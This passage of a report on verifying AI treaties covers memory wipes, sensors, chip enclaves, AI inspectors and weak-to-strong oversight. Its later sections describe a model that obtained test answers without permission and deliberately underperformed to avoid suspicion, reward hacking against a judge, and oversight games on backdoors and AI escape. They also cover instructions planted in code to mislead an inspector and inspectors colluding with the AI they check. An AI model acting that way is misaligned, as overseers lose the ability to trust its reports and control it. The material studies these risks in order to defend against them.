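A cheating prover could get the right answers from a second machine that still had the data. Earlier methods ruled this out by assuming that the prover was isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that isolation is unnecessary if communication with the second machine is slow enough. The verifier sets a time limit that is long enough for the prover to read its own memory but too short for it to fetch the answer from the second machine.

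If the verifier sent all the random data itself, filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a rack would take two to three hours over a standard 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of an alternative that Bursuc and colleagues developed, in which the rack generates the data from a short random seed. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so a prover who has deleted a value has to redo a long chain of calculations to recover it. In Amodo Design's set-up, recovering a value takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor can calculate only about 40,900 in the one millisecond it has to answer.

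The method wastes a lot of computation, because the machine must discard any value that would be too easy to recalculate. In one version, the machine had to generate about 2,000 times as many values as it kept, and filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections that different processors fill at the same time made the filling much faster.

The company has wiped nearly all the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, together with its attached drive. It has not wiped a full AI rack, and its estimates for Nvidia's GB200 system come from tests on an H200 server and a single one-terabyte drive. Wiping everything in the GB200 system, including 15 terabytes of disk, could take more than 24 hours. Wiping a server tray without the disks would take about 43 minutes.

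Disks are slow at writing large amounts of data because their advertised speed applies only to short bursts. The drive that Amodo Design tested was advertised to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and averaged about 160 mebibytes a second over the whole terabyte.

A 24-hour wipe once a month would use about 3% of the rack's working time, but the rack could take in 26 terabytes between wipes, enough for about 950 compressed updates. A 43-minute wipe every day would use the same 3% and leave the rack far less time to accumulate data.

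The wipe would also leave some memory untouched. Amodo Design expects this to be less than one gibibyte if the server runs a minimal operating system. But disks have spare capacity that the server can't normally reach, and by one reading of the company's figures, this totals more than 100 terabytes per rack. A prover who rewrote the disks' built-in software might be able to store a model there.

Moving the disks out of the racks would solve both problems. Each rack would have only fast memory, and after a wipe it would reload its model from a guarded store of approved files. Amodo Design is studying this, along with writing to several disks in parallel and wiping only part of the system each time. Network switches also have memory, and the company has not worked out how to wipe it yet. All the memory in a rack also has to be full at the same time, or the prover could move data to whichever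 part the test had not reached.

### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter can help show whether a data centre did more work than its operator declared. The verifier estimates how much energy each declared job should have used and compares the total with the meter reading. Unexplained energy use may mean the operator left out a job.

The accuracy of the estimates limits what this method can detect. If they are uncertain by 5%, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could conceal the work of 500 of them. At 30% of their peak speed, those 500 chips perform almost 4 × 10²³ operations a month and would pass the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ within three months. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use and efficiency as an unsolved research problem, along with making suitable sensors and tamper-evident enclosures.

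It is harder to tell from such measurements what kind of work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought power readings might distinguish training from inference if the prover gave the verifier temporary access to its code, which would supply correctly labelled examples of both. But a prover can make one kind of work imitate the physical signals of another, so a verifier should not rely on these signals alone. Readings from the chip itself, such as its temperature or how busy it is, are even weaker evidence because the prover controls the chip.

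The verifier could also require the prover to fill any spare capacity with dummy calculations whose results are easy to check, leaving no room for a hidden job. This is difficult because a chip generating text often uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Nobody has shown how to fill the unused capacity without badly slowing text generation.

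Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses sensors for another purpose, to detect hidden communication. The verifier installs sensors in the building that pick up suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. The sensors send the verifier only an alarm, so they reveal very little about the prover's work. Both sides occasionally inspect them to make sure they work as intended.

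### Security features in the chips

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor that runs code the machine's owner cannot read or change. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, which it calls Confidential Computing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the technology also lets an outsider confirm which code is running in the enclave. Two governments could use it to test a model without seeing each other's secrets.

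A *signed workload report* covers more of what the chip does. The chip records which program, model and data it used and signs the record with its secret key. This is the most direct way to observe the computation, but as with replay, a prover might disguise what the program does.

The third proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which puts a second, trusted processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart say this processor could take snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. It could therefore enforce a bandwidth cap on each chip. Trying to open the enclosure would destroy the chip.

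| Mechanism | What it can prove | Whom both sides must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | That particular code ran without the owner reading or changing it | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and anyone who holds its keys | On sale, but researchers keep finding ways to break it |
| Signed workload report | Which program, model and data the chip used | The same companies, and the authors of the reporting software | Chips can sign reports about their own software; reliable reports on whole workloads are still research |
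| FlexHEG | That the chip followed an agreed rule | Whoever designs, makes and inspects the second processor and the enclosure | Designs exist, with little visible progress towards a product |

Trust is a bigger obstacle here than it is for bandwidth caps. An American company designs the chips in most of the world's AI data centres. If that company gave the US government copies of the secret keys, an American data centre could forge reports and China would have no way to tell.

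FlexHEG's designers try to reduce this problem by publishing the whole design of the second processor and letting both sides inspect the factory. But an inspector would still have to show that the finished chip matches the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that it could take engineers less than two years to design and test one version that can be fitted to existing chips.

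Secure enclaves are more useful in agreements where the main worry is a private company rather than a rival state, because few companies could persuade the chipmaker to hand over its keys. The FAR.AI talk describes the existing features as a patchwork and proposes extending them to cover whole data centres, combined with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check.

### Combining the restrictions with replay

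A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave a rack, and sampled replay tests whether that data is the genuine output of an approved model. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that even under replay, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token of about 17 bits. If the same proportion held for all traffic under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, only about 60 kilobytes a second could carry hidden data. The 27-gigabyte update from the Covenant-72B example would then take more than five days to send instead of 46 minutes, and training would be about 1,500 times slower instead of ten times. Daily wipes would erase the update before the rack finished sending it.

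Replay is less useful for incoming data, because the prover chooses the requests and can put almost anything in them. The cap limits how fast a rack can receive new weights, and the wipes limit how long it can keep them. Wipes and power meters also help against hidden jobs that run between requests, which replay can't detect. For this reason, Cankaya's design includes memory wipes too.

Caps and wipes could be much of what is needed to enforce an agreement that only bans large training runs. The verifier can't use them to tell which model a company is running or whether someone is using it for cyberattacks, so an agreement that covers those things also needs replay or a similar method. They are also unsuitable for any data centre where the agreement allows training, because they would slow permitted runs as much as forbidden ones. Under Plan A, the sites that train frontier models would have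 to keep their fast networks, and the verifier would have to check the training itself.

Lucid Computing proposes its restrictions as a first phase that governments could install while engineers finish the taps and audit rooms. Neither the restrictions nor the replay system is ready. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical replay test, on a rack of H200s. Lucid is developing a first version of its restrictions to test against attack. Lucid also runs a site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures.

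## Jobs an AI inspector could do

Replay can show that an approved model produced an answer, and bandwidth caps can slow forbidden training. Neither measure shows what the answer was for, so someone still has to read it. An *AI inspector* is an AI system that a verifier uses to examine evidence of compliance.

### Why people can't do all the inspecting

The fleet of 200,000 chips in the earlier example handles 17 billion requests a day. If each took a minute to read, reading them all would take about 35 million people working eight-hour days. Random sampling removes nearly all of this work. If the verifier checks 10,000 requests a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, because many are long technical conversations, about 210 people could do it. Covering all 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks at the same rate would take about 18,000 people, which would be expensive but possible.

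Secrecy is the harder problem. The samples would include medical records, unreleased code and perhaps military plans. No government would let 210 foreign officials read them every day, because the officials would remember what they read. An AI inspector can read the same material inside the audit room and report one agreed verdict. The two sides can then erase the inspector and everything it read.

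AI systems already find flaws in ordinary software and write proofs for it. Engineers have built a prototype for reading private code. The other jobs in the table are still proposals.

| Job | What the inspector reads | What it reports | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sampled work | A request, its answer and the conversation around it | Permitted, forbidden or unsure | Proposed; AI companies filter chats in a similar way |
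| Reading code | Programs, settings and job records | Training, inference or unsure | Prototype, tested on research software |
| Checking documents and research logs | Plans, experiment records, instructions to AI agents | Whether the documents match the recorded work | Proposed; the code-reading prototype does part of it |
| Sorting outside evidence | Satellite images, customs and energy data | A ranked list of places to visit | Proposed |
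| Finding flaws in monitoring equipment | Designs and source code | Suspected flaws, with demonstrations | In use on ordinary software |
| Writing proofs for the equipment's software | Source code and a statement of what it should do | A proof that a computer can check | In use on ordinary software |

### A model as a trusted go-between

Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. They could both tell the same friend, who would name the richer one and keep the figures secret. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model in place of the friend. The two sides agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what they may feed into it and what it may answer. The millionaires would each enter a whole number, and the model could answer only "first" or "second".

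In another of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted, and the company wants to keep its code private. The model reads the code and the database, and can answer only yes or no. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested a similar approach for treaties, in which two governments would jointly build an "evaluations bot" that has full access to a model's weights and runs repeated experiments on it, since neither government would easily trust the other's staff with that access.

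The go-between must keep no memory of what it reads, and data must enter and leave only through agreed channels. The first condition is awkward to meet on current hardware. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the security features of Nvidia's H100 can't guarantee that the chip retains nothing, so its operators would have to isolate the machine and switch its power off and on between uses.

Cryptography offers two other ways to answer a question about secret data: zero-knowledge proofs and *multi-party computation*. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing those secrets to each other. The table adapts a comparison by Shumailov and colleagues.

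| | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation | Model as go-between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | An exact statement about one party's secrets | An exact calculation on several parties' secrets | An open-ended question in ordinary language |
| What both sides must trust | Mathematics | Mathematics and, in some versions, that the parties don't collude | The model and the machine it runs on |
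| What drives the cost | The size of the calculation when written as a circuit | The same | Running the model on the text |
| Basis of the guarantee | Proof | Proof | Tests |

Many questions an inspector would ask are hard to put into equations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the example of whether a program follows a policy on handling data. A language model can at least attempt such a question. But Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the model's guarantees are weaker, partly unavoidably, because ordinary language is too imprecise to define a correct answer for every case.

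Models are also a poor choice for exact questions that a short program could answer. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether each point in a network had a different colour from its neighbours. It answered correctly only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. Current models are far more capable, but ordinary software would still be better for comparing hashes or adding up operations in the audit room.

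Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the first working version of a go-between and measured how much it leaked. They ran three small language models in a secure enclave and, in one test, had each model answer questions about a private document. Without further protection, hostile questions drew sensitive words out of two of the models every time and out of the third 57% of the time. They then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer before release. Together, these protections cut the leak rate to about 1%, or up to 3% counting paraphrases. But the document's owner had to list the sensitive words in advance, which nobody could do for all the traffic in a data centre.

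The check added about nine seconds to an answer that otherwise took two or three. For comparison, Duddu and He cite a multi-party system that takes about five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 500 tokens of reasoning about one sample would take almost 42 hours.

Both sides also have to be sure which model is running, and the simplest way is to use one whose weights are public. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that an attacker with a copy can practise against it in private. A prover could try thousands of disguises for a forbidden request and use only those the copy accepts.

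### Judging whether sampled work was permitted

Deciding whether a request had a permitted purpose takes judgement. Suppose an agreement lets people use approved models for anything except AI research, and a sampled request is for help with a training program that keeps running out of memory. It could come from a student or from a secret project. The inspector would need the rest of the conversation, and perhaps other requests from the same customer, before it could answer "permitted", "forbidden" or "unsure".

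Sampling works for this job only if the forbidden use is common. If 1,000 of the fleet's 17 billion daily requests were for help planning a cyberattack, a verifier who read 10,000 samples a day would find one about every 1,700 days. Large-scale automated AI research might involve millions of requests a day, so the same sampling would soon find some.

A small, fast model could screen every request to find rarer violations. Scher and Thiergart describe such filters, which would run inside the data centre and resemble the ones AI companies use against misuse. They estimated in 2024 that a version for treaties would take one to two years to develop. It would also need a very low error rate, because a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 17 billion requests a day would raise 17 million false alarms daily.

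### How many alarms are real

Sampling has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one of the day's 10,000 samples is a real violation and the inspector always recognises it, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted samples. The inspector then raises about ten false alarms for one real one. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for treaty inspection.

That single violation would be serious, because one violation in 10,000 samples implies about 1.7 million forbidden requests a day across the fleet. But even if the prover is honest, the same inspector raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. People could review eleven alarms a day, but each review could expose a customer's secrets.

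A second inspector could examine only the samples that the first one flagged, and the verifier would act only if both agree. If the second has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it repeats only 0.1% of the false alarms. That leaves one false alarm every hundred days, and 99% of the remaining alarms are real. The table shows what happens if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

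| Share of the first inspector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| No second inspector | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 10 | 9% |

Two copies of one model with the same instructions would be close to the bottom row. A model from an American company and one from a Chinese company would probably do better, but they are trained on much of the same text and may flag the same requests as suspicious, such as a toxicologist's questions about nerve agents. A prover who could test disguises on both models could also look for a disguise that gets past both.

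The two governments could first measure how often the inspectors' mistakes overlap by giving both a large set of requests known to be permitted. If both inspectors never flagged the same request in about three million tests, the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of sampling would give the governments 95% confidence that the joint false-alarm rate is below one in a million, the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

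Requiring both inspectors to agree also means missing more violations. If each independently recognised 90% of them, both would recognise only 81%. This matters much more for a single event than for a continuing violation, because a prover who produced one forbidden sample a day would still have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection for three days.

### Reading code

An AI inspector could read the source code, settings and job records to check for a training program disguised as something else, then report "training", "inference" or "unsure". The prover would not have to show the code to any person on the other side.

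*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about private code. Before the audit, the prover computes a hash of every file and commits to the list, so it can't alter a file in response to a question. The inspector, a language model meant to run in a secure enclave, can list, search and read the files. The verifier's own AI system breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them to the inspector. A filter blocks every reply except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". The inspector keeps no memory of the session after it ends.

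A reply chosen from four possibilities carries at most two bits of information. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions, so a session can leak no more than about 80 bits, too few to reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key. But a verifier could extract the key in four sessions, so the two sides would need to limit the total across audits. The amount that can leak also depends on how often the inspector reports. Separate verdicts on 10,000 samples a day could carry up to 20,000 bits, while one verdict for the whole day could carry only two.

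Rowstron tested the prototype on the code for 21 published computer science papers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. The verifier's AI system had to determine whether the code implemented a given paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. It correctly answered "no" to both questions every time it received the wrong paper. When it received the right paper, 37 of its 42 answers were the expected "yes", and Rowstron's own inspection suggested that the system was right about the other five.

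The answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete and tested, so switching papers should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases, but a state accused of breaking a treaty would be unlikely to accept a verdict that might change on a second run.

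The test was also easier than a treaty inspection would be. Rowstron only emulated the enclave and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, so Google's servers received parts of the code. Models small enough to run inside the enclave were less capable. The 21 papers weren't meant to deceive anyone, whereas a treaty inspector might have to detect code and data designed to fool a replay, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

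A dishonest prover could also plant instructions in the files, such as a comment telling the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that the system can't reliably prevent this. Instead, the system keeps a signed record of everything the inspector read, which would preserve the evidence if someone became suspicious later. That might deter a company that could end up in court, but a state may care less about being exposed years later if it has already trained its model.

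The verifier must also know that the code the inspector read is the code that ran. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using two certificates to establish this. One shows that a program was built from source code with a certain hash, and the other shows that source code with the same hash passed an automated audit, which could include an AI inspector. Both certificates come from secure enclaves, so two rival states would again have to trust the company that made the chips. The audit room avoids this by having each side check the hashes on its own machine.

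### Checking documents and research logs

Negotiators may also want to restrict research that uses few or no chips, but traffic records are little help with this. An AI inspector could read a laboratory's research plans, experiment logs and instructions to its AI agents, and report whether they match the work recorded at the data centre. If a laboratory declared 400 small training runs but its logs referred to 520, the inspector would report the mismatch without revealing the purpose of any run. Scher and Thiergart suggest saving the logs of relevant AI systems for such checks.

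Rowstron's prototype has already made one such comparison, when it audited its own code against an early draft of Rowstron's paper. The draft described limits on the number of questions the verifier could ask, and the system correctly reported that the code didn't yet have them.

That was an honest mistake in a small project, but a laboratory that wanted to deceive the inspector could keep a second set of logs or discuss the forbidden work only in person. Forging a complete record would be harder if hundreds of people and AI agents worked on the project, because the false logs would have to match each other and the data from the taps. The inspector would be least likely to catch a small group working on paper.

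### Sorting satellite, customs and energy data

An AI system that searches for hidden chips requires much less trust from the other side. The verifier already has the satellite images, trade records and energy data, or can buy them, so it can run any model it likes on its own computers. The system only suggests places to visit, so a wrong suggestion means only a wasted trip. Scher and Thiergart mention better monitoring of the chip supply chain as one possible use of AI in verification.

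In the earlier example of 20,000 chips spread over ten of a thousand possible sites, inspectors needed 67 random visits for an even chance of finding at least one hidden cluster. If an AI system could narrow the list to 200 sites without dropping any of the ten, about 13 visits would give the same chance. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do this. Researchers have few confirmed examples of hidden AI data centres to train or test it on, and a government that knew what the system looked for could make its sites look ordinary.

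The same difficulty arises when a model is used to identify a chip's workload from its power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart suppose that training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%. A prover could then slow its training until the readings looked like inference, and the run would take only twice as long.

### Finding flaws before installation

Network taps, relays and the computers in the audit room would all contain software that a rival might attack. Before installing a device, each government could give its design and source code to its own AI systems and ask them to list suspected flaws and provide a demonstration of each. Both governments could then run the demonstrations, so neither would have to trust the other's AI.

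AI systems already find software flaws on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, the company and its partners have since identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. People still do part of the work. Outside security firms sort through Claude's findings in open-source software and notify its maintainers (Anthropic, 2026).

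A search that finds no flaws doesn't prove that there are none. It also doesn't cover alterations to the chips themselves, which an attacker can make without changing any software. Each government would report a flaw that exposed its own data, but it might conceal one that let it read the other side's. If one country's models were much better at finding flaws, the other would have good reason to fear that the equipment was less safe than the joint list suggested.

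### Writing machine-checked proofs

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some inputs. A separate program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. Two governments that distrust each other's AI could also accept proofs written by it. China, for example, could accept a proof from an American model after running the checker on its own computers, and the United States could do the same with a Chinese model's proof.

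Until recently, such proofs took too much expert labour for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which they built programs, proved correct, that check the results of other software. It reports that AI made it practical to apply strict checks to every component. Because the software in a network tap can be simple, the work of proving it correct may no longer be the main obstacle.

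A proof covers only certain properties under certain conditions. For example, it might show that a tap's software can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the tap computes the correct hash.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes other ways proved software can fail. In that project, the AI agents also wrote the *specifications*, the statements of what each program should do. No proof can show that a specification captures what people wanted, and independent reviewers found errors in the specifications that the agents' tests had missed. The proof tools also contained bugs, some of which let an ordinary program "prove" a false statement.

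The project also showed that proofs must extend to the final output, because a proved checker is useless if unproved code then prints the wrong verdict. In the audit room, for example, a program could compare two hashes correctly and then report a mismatch as a pass.

A specification for a network tap might require the tap to send a hash of every group of packets. If the specification didn't also forbid the tap to send anything else, or to vary the timing of its messages, a tap that leaked customers' data could still be proved correct. So engineers from both governments would have to read the specification themselves, which should be manageable for a device that only copies, hashes and sends.

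## Whether a weaker AI can check a stronger one

The most capable AI systems will often be the ones under inspection, and each government may be unwilling to let its rival's best model read its secrets. The inspector may therefore have to be a *weaker AI*, a model clearly less capable than the systems whose development or use it helps to check. Whether a weaker AI is good enough depends mainly on whether it has to check a fact or make a judgement.

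### Facts and judgements

When the audit room replays a recorded answer, it checks whether the rerun matches the record. This comparison is no harder when the answer came from a system far more capable than any person than when it came from a small chatbot, though a larger model takes more computation to rerun. Counting chips and adding up operations don't get harder either, and a proof checker will reject an invalid step whoever wrote the proof.

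Suppose a sampled record shows an AI agent working on a more stable way to update a large table of numbers. The work is harmless if the table is a company's accounts, but if it holds a model's weights, the agent may be inventing a training method that the agreement bans. The inspector has to understand the method well enough to recognise its purpose, which becomes harder as the agent's ideas become less familiar and its explanations more persuasive. Testing what a model can do has the same problem. MIRI reports that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, although a slowdown might let the evaluators catch up.

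A more capable AI can still threaten a factual check by attacking the equipment. It might find a flaw in a network tap that the inspectors' own models missed. Comparing two hashes stays easy, but protecting the machine that compares them becomes harder, which is a good reason to keep that machine simple.

Negotiators can write some rules so that inspectors check facts instead of making judgements. The compartmentalisation test, for example, measures how much input and computation each job needs, so the inspector doesn't have to judge whether unfamiliar code is secretly training a model. An agreement could also allow only listed research methods, so that a developer would have to explain or stop any work that the inspector marked "unsure". This helps when a weak inspector flags work it doesn't understand, but not when it confidently accepts a false explanation. Honest developers would also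 face more delays as their AI's work became harder to follow.

### Reasons to prefer a weaker inspector

Both governments can freeze a weaker model and study it for months before they rely on it. Companies replace their leading models several times a year, and each replacement would need new tests. If both sides hold the frozen weights and run them with exact replay, each can also reproduce any verdict on its own hardware. A small model also takes less compute to run, so it can check more samples.

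A weaker inspector is also less able to pursue its own aims. A highly capable model with hidden aims might encode a rival's secrets in its verdicts or cooperate with the AI it was supposed to check. A weaker model could try this too, but would be more likely to make mistakes that people noticed.

The main objection to using a weaker AI as an inspector is that it may not understand what it reads. An inspector whose training ended in 2026 might not recognise a training method invented in 2029. The AI under inspection could also mislead the inspector by making forbidden work look ordinary. Anthropic has described a version of Claude Mythos that obtained the answers to a test without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Companies also often train their smaller models on the output of their larger ones, so the two may share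 blind spots.

### Games between stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the outcome of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this, then gave each model an *Elo rating*, the kind of score used in chess, for each role.

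Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. With a 400-point gap there, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Skill at detecting deception doesn't rise at the same rate as general ability, so the overseer's chance of success differs between games.

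| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

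These estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Plan A's gradually rising ceiling would allow something similar. But every step has to succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of three steps all succeeding would be about 51%. For ten yearly steps with a 90% chance each, it would be about 35%.

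In Backdoor Code, more capable models had an advantage because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In Debate and Wargames, the side trying to defeat oversight gained little from being more capable, while more capable overseers usually did better. The low success rate in Wargames may therefore be due as much to the rules of the game as to the capability gap between the models.

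Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. They told the models to misbehave instead of training them to, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. An AI that plays the part of an escaping system in a story might also behave quite differently if it had a real chance to escape.

### Giving the inspector an opponent to listen to

An inspector is in a weak position if the only explanation of a suspicious record comes from the prover. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than when two advisers argued against each other, and many human judges reached the wrong answer because the adviser obscured the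 relevant evidence.

In an inspection, the verifier could supply a capable model as the opponent. It would run in the audit room, read the record and point out anything that looked wrong to the weaker inspector. The two sides would then erase the capable model. The weaker model would still decide, so nobody would have to trust the stronger one's conclusions.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a similar arrangement on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong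 answers.

| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | No clear change |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | No clear change |

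The critic helped the Gemini judge even though that judge could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself, so a large gap in ability doesn't make checking impossible. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked the solution much less often when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

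Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as before. For an inspector, this would mean missing fewer violations without raising many more false alarms. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one short criticism might be enough.

These models had not been trained against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that was. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever the judge, a smaller, frozen model, accepted its answer. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model soon became more accurate than the judge, but then it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its accuracy fell while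 its reward kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues then also trained the larger model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The larger model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

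The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which could be too short to explain a subtle violation. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic fooled the judge with spurious criticisms.

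A frozen inspector never changes, so the two governments can study it, but a prover with a copy can also practise against it. This is a serious problem. The verifier could keep a reserve inspector that the prover has never seen, but the prover would then have to let an unfamiliar model read its secrets.

Debate seems to help people more reliably than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser did not help.

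The results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models knew most of the answers before the debate, so this test is weak evidence about questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

This is a reason for an agreement to have people judge the difficult cases when they can be shown the evidence. For cases that must stay in the audit room, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests another option. Its two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. The method also requires both advisers to be honest, because its cooperative format would make it easier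 for two capable models to deceive the inspector together.

### How closely the games resemble an inspection

Inspectors have one advantage over the overseers in these games, which is that they can check many records of the same activity. Suppose an inspector recognises a forbidden job only 10% of the time, as in Backdoor Code. If its mistakes were independent, a prover with 30 such jobs in the sample would have about a 4% chance of going undetected. But a disguise that gets past a frozen model once will probably get past it again, so the other 29 checks may add almost nothing. A later inspector with different weaknesses could re-examine the stored recordings.

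Inspectors can also compare a suspicious text with physical evidence. A debate judge may have only the debaters' words, but a treaty inspector can find out how many chips the job used and which weights it loaded, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help much if it doesn't match the operations the chips performed.

In other respects the games are easier than real verification. They often contain about as many wrong answers as right ones, while almost all the records in a real data centre would be of permitted work. If a judge checked 10,000 permitted samples a day and was right about 90% of them, it would wrongly flag 1,000. The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could measure the judge's mistakes, but governments will have few confirmed violations to learn from. No experiment has given the stronger side a state's resources and years to prepare.

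The experiments therefore support pairing a weaker inspector with a capable critic, particularly on evidence the inspector can check for itself, but not relying on the inspector's unaided opinion about research it can't follow.

### Faults in AI judges

An AI judge can be unreliable even when the work is within its abilities. One well-studied fault is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues found significant self-preference in GPT-4 in 2025.

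This bias could affect even an inspector that never ranks answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also cites research in which the bias persisted when judges answered only yes-or-no questions about an answer, the form that treaty verdicts would probably take. Judges may also favour closely related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), judges favoured the related model's output in nine of the twelve pairings between different models based on Alibaba's Qwen. An inspector from the same family as the model it checks might therefore accept that model's explanations too readily.

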